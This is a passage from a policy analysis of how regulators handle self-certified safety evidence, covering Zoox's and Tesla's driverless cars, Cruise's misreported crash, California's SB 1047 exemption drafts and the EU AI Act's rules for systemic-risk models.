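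Gujarat also had penalties in force when auditors were misreporting 29 percent of readings. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its licence, and the regulator could void that auditor's reports for other factories. These penalties did little because the regulator distrusted the audits, barely read them and so seldom caught anyone.

Penalties work better against a specific false statement than against a bad estimate. If a company must register each test in advance and certify that it has reported every run, then a company that leaves out failed runs has made a false statement, which an investigator can prove from the laboratory's records without waiting for an accident.

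## Robotaxis without steering wheels: Zoox, Cruise and Tesla

In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars, granted Amazon's subsidiary Zoox an exemption to carry paying passengers in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA had to decide whether the car was at least as safe as an ordinary one, and most of the evidence came from Zoox. The agency was satisfied with the car's equipment, but its administrator said it still wanted to make sure the driving software would work properly. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had applied for the same kind of exemption before it gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash. Tesla has put a similar car on the road by certifying that it meets the standards.

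### Who has to prove what

Unlike the FAA, which approves an aircraft design before it carries passengers, NHTSA does not approve cars. Each manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and doesn't have to send the agency any evidence. Zoox (2022) summarised the rules in a letter to NHTSA, saying that a manufacturer must take reasonable care but may rely on physical tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or its own technical judgment. NHTSA can test the car after certification, but it must find a problem before it can act.

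If a car doesn't meet a standard, its manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, which NHTSA carries out through part 555 of its regulations. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof and must show one of four things: that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship and it has tried in good faith to comply; that the exemption would help it develop or road-test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires; that the exemption would help it develop or road-test a low-emission vehicle without lowering safety unreasonably; or that the standards prevent it from selling a car whose overall safety is at least equal to that of cars that comply. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Zoox applied on the fourth ground, which allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

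On the overall-safety ground, Zoox had to show only that its car was at least as safe overall as one that complies with the standards. It did not have to show that crashes were impossible, which no car could do. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, many of them in crashes involving compliant cars. Because the test compares overall safety, a manufacturer can make up for a weakness in one system with a strength in another.

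### Zoox certifies its own car

Zoox's car has two rows of seats that face each other, and it can drive in either direction. The company at first thought it did not need an exemption, and on June 30, 2022, it certified that the car met every applicable standard.

Zoox's physical testing was fairly conventional. The company told NHTSA that it had assessed 20 standards using the agency's published test procedures as written, and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it designed its own way of applying the car's controls and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. It hired many of the same laboratories that NHTSA uses.

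Zoox made a more ambitious legal argument. Some standards seem to require equipment for a human driver, and Zoox interpreted them according to the safety purpose the equipment served. This approach had some precedent. In 1999 NHTSA considered a hybrid car whose engine restarted in a way that broke the literal wording of a 1968 standard, and interpreted the standard to allow the design because it still met the standard's purpose. But Zoox was extending that reasoning from a car with a driver to cars without one.

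NHTSA responded to the certification with a list of questions. One asked whether the car had a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel turns back and, if not, how Zoox had decided that the car complied with the standard on lamps. The public copy of Zoox's reply has blank spaces in place of its answer to that question and its explanations of how it worked out which standards applied to the car and how it knew that the car met them. Those questions are central to any self-certification, but outsiders can read only Zoox's general account of its method.

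In March 2023 NHTSA opened a formal investigation. Its staff inspected two of the cars and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a car instead of seeking an exemption.

In a letter on June 5, Zoox (2025) asked NHTSA for an exemption "to resolve this matter" while still defending its certification. The company maintained that it had read the standards reasonably and in good faith, but acknowledged that NHTSA thought they required controls, wipers and mirrors even in a car that nobody drives. Six months after the inspection report, Zoox was still running robotaxis that NHTSA believed were illegal, and it said it would keep them on public roads while the agency considered the request.

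### The demonstration exemption

Zoox made this first request under section 30114, which allows exemptions for purposes such as research and demonstrations. Unlike the overall-safety ground in section 30113, section 30114 doesn't require a finding of equal safety. NHTSA had used it mainly for imported vehicles, and Zoox's was the agency's first demonstration exemption for an automated vehicle built in America. NHTSA withheld all the attachments to Zoox's request from the public because Zoox had claimed they were confidential.

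NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption by letter on August 4, 60 days after the request, with 28 conditions. Zoox could not charge fares and could drive only on listed roads, at no more than 25 miles an hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City, California, and 45 in the county that includes Las Vegas. It had to keep the cars off the road in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 miles an hour. A trained employee had to be on duty at all times, ready to tell any car to stop or pull over. Zoox also had to remove or cover every statement that the cars complied with federal standards, and NHTSA closed its investigation (NHTSA).

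Under the reporting conditions, Zoox had one business day to report a crash or an injury, and five to report other risky events, such as a car stopping in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needing help to move. Each month it had to list every unplanned occasion when the software disengaged or a person helped it, every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds and every case of very hard braking.

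These smaller events are useful because they are much more common than deaths. In June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, where firefighters had not yet put out traffic cones. It braked hard and stopped, then backed out with guidance from a remote employee. A test track might never have reproduced that situation. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the company told NHTSA five days later, as the exemption required. Zoox had found no injuries and no similar events, but after discussions with the agency it decided to issue a recall and updated the software (Zoox, 2026).

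NHTSA also limited the fleet's size. Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at once until it had submitted a full month's report and certain performance figures, met the agency and "reasonably" considered its feedback. This is a staged authorisation, in which the regulator allows a small operation first and a larger one after it has seen some results. But the published condition set no minimum standard for the performance figures. NHTSA could still have stopped the expansion, since it kept the power to change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion. With an explicit threshold, everyone would have known beforehand which results counted as poor.

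The public cannot tell which figures NHTSA wanted because the published letter omits their description, along with all of condition 8.

### The petition and its blank spaces

On August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the demonstration exemption, Zoox applied under section 30113 for permission to run a commercial service. The application covered parts of eight standards and came with nine appendices. NHTSA then asked for more information about the car's design, driving software and operations, and Zoox answered in January 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), NHTSA published redacted versions of all this material and gave the public 30 days to comment. The agency received 120 comments.

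NHTSA requires a company that wants to keep information confidential to justify the request and supply a redacted version. Companies have some good reasons to ask, since competitors could learn a lot from the details of a sensor system. Zoox might also have given the agency less if it had expected everything to be published. NHTSA staff could still study the full versions.

Redaction removes one of the main checks on self-submitted evidence, which is outside scrutiny. Outsiders could criticise Boeing's assumption about MAX 7 pilots because they could read it. If Zoox made a similarly weak assumption about its software and the relevant page is redacted, only NHTSA can find it.

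TTD (2026), a federation of American transport unions, made much the same complaint, arguing that without "comprehensive, transparent, and verifiable information" the petition had not shown an equal level of safety, so NHTSA should reject it entirely. If NHTSA granted it anyway, TTD wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its cars at all times and to report on its safety workforce. The federation had an economic interest as well as a safety concern, because its members include bus drivers, who share the road with robotaxis and may eventually compete with them for work. Its point about verification is still right, because no commenter could have checked evidence that Zoox had withheld.

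The petition's supporters could not check Zoox's evidence either. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, and the American Council of the Blind (2026) backed the petition, as did Crenshaw for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, argued that exemptions suit technology that meets or exceeds the safety aims of existing standards. Blind people have an interest in a car that needs no driver, which is relevant to whether the exemption is in the public interest but is not evidence of how often the car will crash.

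### The equipment and the driver

NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, because it judged the car to be at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, told Reuters he was confident that the systems on the car "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*. But he added that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

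This division follows from the standards, which regulate the car and have never regulated the driver's skill. The states test that skill when they issue licences. Morrison expects NHTSA to write the first federal standards for automated driving systems before the end of the Trump administration. Until then, the agency has no required level of driving performance to compare Zoox's software with.

For some of the eight standards, the equipment alone is easy to compare. The brake standard requires a pedal, which Zoox's car lacks, but a laboratory can measure the car's stopping distance whether a person or a computer applies the brakes. Two other standards, on interior impacts and crash protection, concern the people inside and matter regardless of who or what is driving. One of Zoox's appendices covered an airbag warning label that American cars normally carry on the sun visor, so part of the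 request may have been about where to put the label.

Equivalence is harder to judge for the standards on wipers, defrosting and mirrors, which exist so that a driver can see. A car with no driver can do without this equipment only if its sensors and software detect its surroundings well enough. Regulators can't compare a clean windshield with a laser scanner without knowing how the software performs in rain, so a finding of equivalence depends partly on the driving system, which Morrison still wanted to watch.

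The exemption reduces this problem by prohibiting the cars from operating in adverse weather. RIES similarly limited its operations when it cut its injection rate at Romulus. Zoox therefore doesn't have to prove that its cars drive well in a storm, but it must still recognise bad weather in time, including when it starts mid-trip.

### How many miles would be enough

An equivalence test needs a figure for both ordinary cars and the new car. American roads have very roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. By the 3 ÷ n rule, Zoox's cars would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is lower.

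A fleet of 2,500 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover that distance in a little under two years. Such a test is far more practical than testing a one-in-a-billion claim about an airliner, but it still requires much more driving than Zoox could have done before the grant. The 64 cars covered by NHTSA's investigation would have needed 75 years at the same annual mileage. Zoox therefore could not have proved from its own road record that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, and any such proof would have to come from the exempted fleet.

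These figures slightly favor Zoox. Its cars drive mostly on city streets at moderate speeds, where human drivers probably kill fewer people per mile than they do on rural highways. A fair comparison would use the lower rate and so require more miles. The 240 million miles must also come from the same driver, and every significant software update changes the driver. In the 2025 letter, NHTSA let Zoox replace the approved version with any later one that had "at least the same level" of functionality. NHTSA didn't specify in that condition who decides whether a new version qualifies. An update might improve the software in many situations but make it worse in one that nobody has tested.

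Injuries and minor crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so Zoox could show a difference in those much sooner. But the figures for human drivers are incomplete. Zoox has to report almost every contact with a road user, while most people who scrape a parked car don't report it to any government agency, so a simple comparison would make the robotaxi look worse than it is. Regulators can correct for this by comparing only crashes serious enough that both kinds of driver reliably report them, such as those that set off an airbag.

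Congress may eventually require a direct comparison with human drivers. A House committee released a draft transport bill in May 2026 that would require makers of automated trucks and buses to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, the manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. Part 555 compares an exempted car with a compliant car but does not specify how good the compliant car's driver is.

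### Permission that can grow or shrink

NHTSA dealt with its uncertainty about the software mainly through the terms of the exemption. Zoox may build up to 2,500 cars in each of the two years, but it may run them only as allowed by a separate document called an Operational Authorization. The first authorization lets Zoox start running the cars, and Zoox can ask NHTSA to widen it as the technology matures, without applying for a new exemption each time.

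Baker Donelson describes the other main terms. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations monthly. The agency can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, and it can order every car to stop operating if it identifies an imminent danger. Zoox must also keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its cars run. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox cannot sell any of the cars to the public. Because Zoox keeps the whole fleet, it can update all the cars or take them off the road at once, which might be much harder for a company whose customers own the cars.

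These terms partly meet TTD's request, because Zoox keeps control of its cars, but they don't make the original evidence easier for outsiders to verify.

Granting permission in stages makes sense because the best evidence comes only from a large fleet. NHTSA doesn't have to decide everything at the start, when it knows least, and a bad result in one city need not affect thousands of cars. For this to work, NHTSA has to be willing to refuse the next stage even after Zoox has built the cars and hired the staff, and passengers have come to rely on the service. The FAA faced similar pressure with Boeing's 767 freighter and kept extending the exemption.

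The later stages will also get less public scrutiny than the first. The public had 30 days to comment on the petition. In its request for comment, NHTSA proposed to change operating terms through published letters and didn't mention another round of comments. Letting the cars drive in rain or on faster roads could matter more to safety than the original exemption from the wiper standard, and the public might learn of the decision only afterwards.

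Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides everywhere.

### What Cruise left out

General Motors and Cruise applied for a part 555 exemption in 2022, three years before Zoox. Their vehicle, the Origin, was a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. While they waited for a decision, Cruise ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco with converted ordinary cars.

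On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA, but its written reports left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

Regulators most needed to know about the dragging. The human driver caused the first impact, and probably no driver could have avoided the second. But the software failed to recognise that a person was under the car and followed a routine meant to make the situation safer. Someone who read only Cruise's reports would have blamed the other driver and learned nothing about this fault.

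Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in 2024 and later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Those are small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits almost certainly hurt Cruise more. NHTSA never granted the exemption petition for the Origin, which General Motors abandoned in 2024 before it stopped funding the robotaxi business. According to Baker Donelson, Zoox's exemption was the first under part 555 for a passenger vehicle with an automated driving system and no manual controls.

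Cruise's written summary left out the end of the event, and investigators could prove this because the car's cameras had recorded it. A written summary lets the company decide where the event ends. NHTSA's 2025 conditions for Zoox would make the same omission harder. After a crash or an injury, Zoox must send video that shows "the entire event", as well as any police report it receives.

The case matters for exemptions because a regulator that lets a fleet grow in stages relies on the company's reports at every stage. A petition is a fixed set of documents that the agency can study for a year, but incident reports arrive continuously, often within a day of the event. Employees also write them when the company has the most to lose from a full account.

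### Tesla and the Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as compliant with all applicable standards, an approach Zoox had tried in 2022.

NHTSA opened an inquiry, AQ26002, the same day (NHTSA, 2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 cars. NHTSA will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Zoox had also reasoned that some requirements do not apply to every design. NHTSA disagreed with Zoox's conclusions but never had to defend its own reading in court, because Zoox applied for an exemption.

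Certification gives Tesla considerable advantages while NHTSA's inquiry is open. The company did not have to publish a petition, answer public comments or prove that the Cybercab is as safe as an ordinary car. It is not bound by the limit of 2,500 cars a year or by an Operational Authorization. NHTSA's investigation of Zoox took 29 months. If the Tesla inquiry takes as long, it will end in February 2029, after Zoox's exemption has expired. An inquiry is not a finding that Tesla broke the law, and the company may have better arguments or a better design than Zoox.

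NHTSA may settle the matter sooner by changing the standards. It has proposed revisions to rules written for human drivers, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and Baker Donelson reports that the agency plans to modify most of the provisions covered by Zoox's exemption. Tesla could also apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. NHTSA announced a rule in July that lets its administrator extend exemptions to vehicles made before the grant, so an exemption could now cover cars Tesla has already built.

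If Tesla's certification stands, a developer with a similar car will have little reason to seek an exemption as Zoox did. It could decide for itself that certain standards do not apply, keep its evidence private and start carrying passengers. NHTSA could still investigate defects and order recalls, but it would have to find the evidence itself.

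## American AI bills that trade a developer's assessment for relief

In 2024, early drafts of a California bill offered AI developers the kind of choice that Tesla made with the Cybercab. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. The early drafts let a company escape most of those duties by certifying, without an official's prior agreement, that its model could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. The Assembly removed this exemption in June, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no developer used it. But the drafts show in some detail how an impossibility test might work for an AI model.

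### What the developer had to rule out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on April 8, covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or that would perform about as well as a model of that size. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, reports that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computing.

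Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. The developer had further duties before release. It could avoid most of these duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. Excluding that possibility requires an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

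The harms listed in the bill were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, at least $500 million of damage from a model doing what would be a crime if a person did it, and other threats of similar severity. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a model covered by the bill.

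The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications, including further training, access to new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out. A developer could not use its model's refusal of dangerous requests to argue that the model was harmless, since somebody might train the refusals away. AMEC's method for Seveso III similarly assumed that a dangerous substance escapes from its tank.

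The dollar figures would have been hard to test. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, quotes the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, as saying the $500 million threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A developer can test whether a model finds flaws in the software that runs a power station, but not whether the resulting attack would cost $300 million or $600 million. The requirement not to come close to a hazardous capability helps a little, because a developer whose model found such flaws could hardly claim to be far from the limit.

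### How the wording changed

The exemption changed its name once and its standard of proof once before it disappeared.

| Draft (2024) | Name of the exemption | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Positive safety determination | That it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| April 16 | Limited duty exemption | The same |
| June 5 | Limited duty exemption | "Reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one |
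| June 20 | None | Reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm |
| August 19 | None | Reasonable care |

The April 16 change was mostly presentational. The earlier draft required every developer to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination. Under the California Legislature's new version, a developer "may" determine whether its model qualifies, which made it clearer that claiming the exemption was optional.

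On June 5, the California Legislature amended the standard of proof, adding that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The AI blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, regarded this as a clarification that did not change the meaning. That is a fair reading, since the word "reasonably" had always softened the phrase. But a developer who is 95 percent sure that its model is harmless might well be able to give reasonable assurance, even though it has not excluded the possibility of danger. The new wording was probably easier to meet, and certainly harder for an opponent to present as a demand for proof beyond all doubt.

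The same draft introduced a circular definition. A capability was now hazardous only if the harm would be much harder to cause without a covered model that "does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", but a model qualified for that exemption if it had no hazardous capability. The change was meant to fix a problem in the April wording, which had developers compare their models with a world that had no covered models. Almost any useful model would look dangerous in that comparison. Zvi welcomed the change because developers would instead compare their models with everything short of the state of the art.

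Even so, the circularity could have caused trouble if somebody had wrongly exempted a dangerous model. Once that model was widely available, a later developer could argue that its own equally dangerous model added no new danger. A court could reject that argument, but only after deciding that the first model had never qualified.

### Qualifying before the model exists

A developer could claim the exemption before training began, when there was nothing to test, by comparing the planned model with a reference model. The planned model had to score lower on all relevant benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models, and could not have greater general capability. The reference could be a model that was too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or any model that already had an exemption.

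This is a sensible way to save work, because if one company has thoroughly tested a powerful model and found it harmless, a second company with a weaker model has little reason to repeat every test. Companies behind the leaders could have obtained exemptions quickly, and only those at the frontier would have had to build a case from scratch. Zvi thought this did "an excellent job" of sparing harmless models. Each model in a chain of comparisons also had to be no more capable than the one before, so developers could not have used a series of small increases in capability to get a dangerous model exempted.

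Every later exemption depends on the first. If the reference developer's tests missed a capability, each model that relied on them might have it too. Boeing's comparison of the MAX 7 with the MAX 8 and MAX 9 had a similar weakness, because all three aircraft had the same inlet.

General benchmarks are also an indirect measure of a specific danger. If a company trained a model that was mediocre at most things on a large collection of virology data, the model might score worse than the reference on every general benchmark but be better at helping someone make a virus. The bill partly covered this case, because an exemption was "unreasonable", and so gave no protection, if the developer ignored reasonably foreseeable risks.

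The comparison was too strict in another respect. Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the reference and has a 90 percent chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark. With 20 benchmarks and independent results, it has only a 12 percent chance of scoring lower on all of them. Real benchmark results tend to be correlated, so the true chance would be higher, but a developer could still lose the exemption because its model got lucky on one benchmark.

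The June 5 draft accidentally made matters worse. Developers were to use the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the definition of a covered model, but the draft had deleted the mention of benchmarks from that definition. Developers would have had to guess which benchmarks counted for the exemption until a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, published guidance, which was due by July 2026.

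### A model just over the threshold

Suppose a company in mid-2024 plans to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, ten percent more than the threshold. The April drafts of the bill cover the model. The June 5 draft does so only if the computing would also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer "reasonably" assesses them.

Zvi cites rough estimates by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. The developer's model would therefore cost about $77 million or $121 million. At the lower price, the bill would not cover the model, and the developer would need no exemption. So whether the bill applied depended on the developer's own calculation.

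If a competitor has already trained a model with three times as much computing power, tested it and claimed an exemption, a developer can expect its own model to be weaker. The developer sends the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its claim. It can then train the model without the shutdown system or written protocol that the bill would otherwise require.

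If the finished model unexpectedly beats the competitor's on a coding benchmark, the comparison has failed. The bill still treats the company as having complied if it erred in good faith, reports the error within 30 days of finishing training, and stops operating the model until it has met the duties it skipped. This rule is generous, but it partly addresses the objection that nobody can certify an untrained model, because the certificate is a forecast that the company has a month to check against the result.

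If no exempt model exists yet, the company has only smaller models to compare with. A company that spends $121 million on computing usually hopes to outperform them, so it probably can't claim the exemption before training. It must put the safeguards in place, train the model and then try to qualify by testing it.

### Qualifying by testing

After training, a developer without an exemption had to test the model as its safety protocol described. If the results gave reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability, the exemption applied from then on.

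As written, the protocol requirements made this route fairly demanding. The developer had to write the protocol before training and give the Frontier Model Division a copy. It had to specify the tests and the results that would count as passing, explain how outside experts would fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities, and include enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. These requirements were close to pre-registration. But the developer wrote the tests and could also change the protocol, as long as it sent the Division the new version within ten business days.

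The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion and its specific methods and results. The June 5 draft also put this certificate under penalty of perjury. The certificate was due within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after the model went into commercial or widespread use. The public could therefore have been using a model for a month before the state received any evidence that it was harmless. If the developer had also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody could have recalled the copies.

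Later modifications would have been the hardest part for a developer to allow for. The Assembly committee compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The original training used 65 million times as many. The committee warned that the leak might be unreliable. A change in behaviour is also a much smaller step than a new ability to make weapons. Still, an outsider could modify a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, so the developer would have had to consider a very large number of possible modifications.

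The June 5 draft limited the problem by no longer treating a fine-tuned model as a derivative of the first developer's model if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is about 2.75 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than most people who modify models would use.

### Who would have checked

The Frontier Model Division would have received the certificates, reviewed them annually, published summaries and told the Attorney General about possible violations. The drafts gave it no power to grant or refuse exemptions, so developers would have exempted themselves, and the state could only have challenged an exemption afterwards. The EU AI Act, by contrast, has a procedure in which a developer puts its case to officials.

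The Future of Life Institute objected that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the Division or accredited third parties to audit developers. The Senate committee agreed that independent audits might be critical, but the June 5 draft offered only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The draft did protect employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the rules. These employees would probably have been the most likely source of evidence about a test the company had left out.

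A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption would have breached every duty it had skipped. Under the June 5 draft, an exemption was unreasonable only if the developer had overlooked a risk, or a weakness in its testing, that certain parties had already identified by the time it released the model. Those parties were other developers of comparable models, the federal standards agency NIST, the Division, and any organisation that NIST or the Division cited. A flaw published by a university researcher would not have counted unless one of these parties had also identified it.

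The bill would therefore have protected the first company to make a particular mistake, as well as a company whose critics found the flaw a week after release. It is somewhat fair not to punish people for what nobody knew, but the bill did not make clear whether such an exemption would continue once the flaw was public. By contrast, EPA must end the exemption at Romulus if waste migrates, with only narrow exceptions.

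The penalties were modest. A court could have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing for a first violation (about $12 million for the $121 million model) and up to 30 percent for later ones (about $36 million). These fines would not have applied to violations before 2026. A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

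The exemption kept some incident reporting, so in that respect it was better designed than the one for weakened pathogens, which lifts the duty to report accidents. The Assembly committee said that none of the bill's later requirements applied to an exempt model, but the June 5 text still required its developer to report some incidents within 72 hours, including any in which the model acted on its own in a way that made a hazardous capability more likely to be used. Theft of an exempt model did not count as an incident, presumably because a harmless model would still be harmless if stolen, but that reasoning fails if the model was exempted by mistake.

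### The catch-22

In the best-known objection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could not meet the exemption's terms because they had to show that a model was safe before training it, but could not test it until they had trained it. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

Under the bill, developers had to consider whether they could rule out a hazardous capability. If they couldn't, they could still train the model with the safeguards in place. The bill forbade training only if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained despite the safeguards. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered the argument to the contrary in April, and it expected most developers to be unable to rule out a hazardous capability before training.

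Companies at the frontier would rarely have qualified early, because nobody can honestly certify before training that a model more capable than any before it will lack a dangerous ability. This is a better version of the objection, but the result is reasonable for an exemption. The burden of proof was on the developer, so a developer with inconclusive evidence had to take the ordinary precautions.

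In the first drafts, the guidance developers had to follow when making the determination included practices recognised by experts in universities and non-profit groups, and standards set by outside bodies. Opponents also complained that they could not tell what would qualify, and the Senate committee conceded that the language was arguably too vague. The April 16 draft dropped the academic and non-profit sources and the outside standards, leaving guidance from NIST and the Division and the practices of companies that made comparable models. This made the rule clearer, but until the agencies published guidance, developers would have judged themselves mostly by their competitors' practices.

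### Why the Assembly removed it

The Assembly committee quoted the catch-22 argument with approval when it proposed abolishing the exemption, although the Senate committee had refuted that argument two months earlier. The Assembly committee also argued that because the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely.

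This is not a strong reason either. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough proxy for its danger, and elsewhere in the same analysis the committee said that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its remedy was to let the Division change the threshold starting in 2027. A new threshold would have changed whether a whole class of models was covered, while the exemption let a developer show that its own model did not pose the same hazard.

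A better argument for removing the exemption is that the developer's assessment might be wrong. A company may find no danger in its model because its tests were poor. That mistake does less damage if the company has kept its shutdown system and its protections against theft, but the exemption let the company drop both on the basis of the same assessment.

That argument is persuasive for a frontier model, because the tests are new and nobody has experience with anything as capable. It is much weaker for a model that is clearly less capable than several others already in wide use without serious harm. The committee abolished both exemptions. It could have dropped only the one for newly tested models and kept the comparison-based one for weaker models, which would have saved their developers some expense at little risk.

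Under the committee's version of the bill, which the California Legislature printed on June 20, developers could still have made an inability argument, but it would have brought them less relief than before. Every developer of a covered model would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm. A company that found that its model could not would have needed few extra safeguards against misuse, but it would still have had to keep the shutdown system, write the protocol and certify its compliance each year. From 2028, it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

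In August, Wiener made further changes, removing the perjury penalty and the plan for a Frontier Model Division, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American common law. A developer fails to give reasonable assurance if the evidence leaves too much doubt about what its model can do. The new standard concerns the developer's conduct instead, so a company that took sensible precautions could meet it even if its model later turned out to be dangerous.

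## The EU AI Act: arguing a model out of the strictest duties

Under the early drafts of SB 1047, a developer could have exempted its own model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires the developer of a very large model to meet the strictest duties until it persuades officials to exempt the model. But a company whose AI system is meant for a sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, may decide for itself that the strict rules don't apply, and officials see its reasoning only if they ask for it.

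### The models under the strictest duties

The Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The provider, the company that puts such a model on the EU market, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A smaller group of models carries "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

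Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the presumption. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

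Each provider estimates its own total, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 30 percent more, or 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold. For this reason, the guidelines tell providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of computing.

The rules for counting computing also affect whether a model reaches the threshold. If a company generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. But if it trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", it needn't count the computing used to train the teacher. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that a student can acquire many of its teacher's abilities while staying under the threshold. Its provider would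 then need no exemption and would not have to submit evidence for one.

### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

*Article 52*, the Act's procedure for these models, requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the amount before the main training run starts. Many notifications will therefore concern a model that doesn't exist yet.

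With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider. The Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider with evenly balanced evidence would lose.

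According to the guidelines, a provider can avoid the strictest duties by showing that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This test compares the model with the most advanced ones, whereas SB 1047 would have compared a new model with one already accepted as harmless. A provider in Europe could therefore succeed without showing that its model is harmless, as long as the model is clearly less capable than the leading ones.

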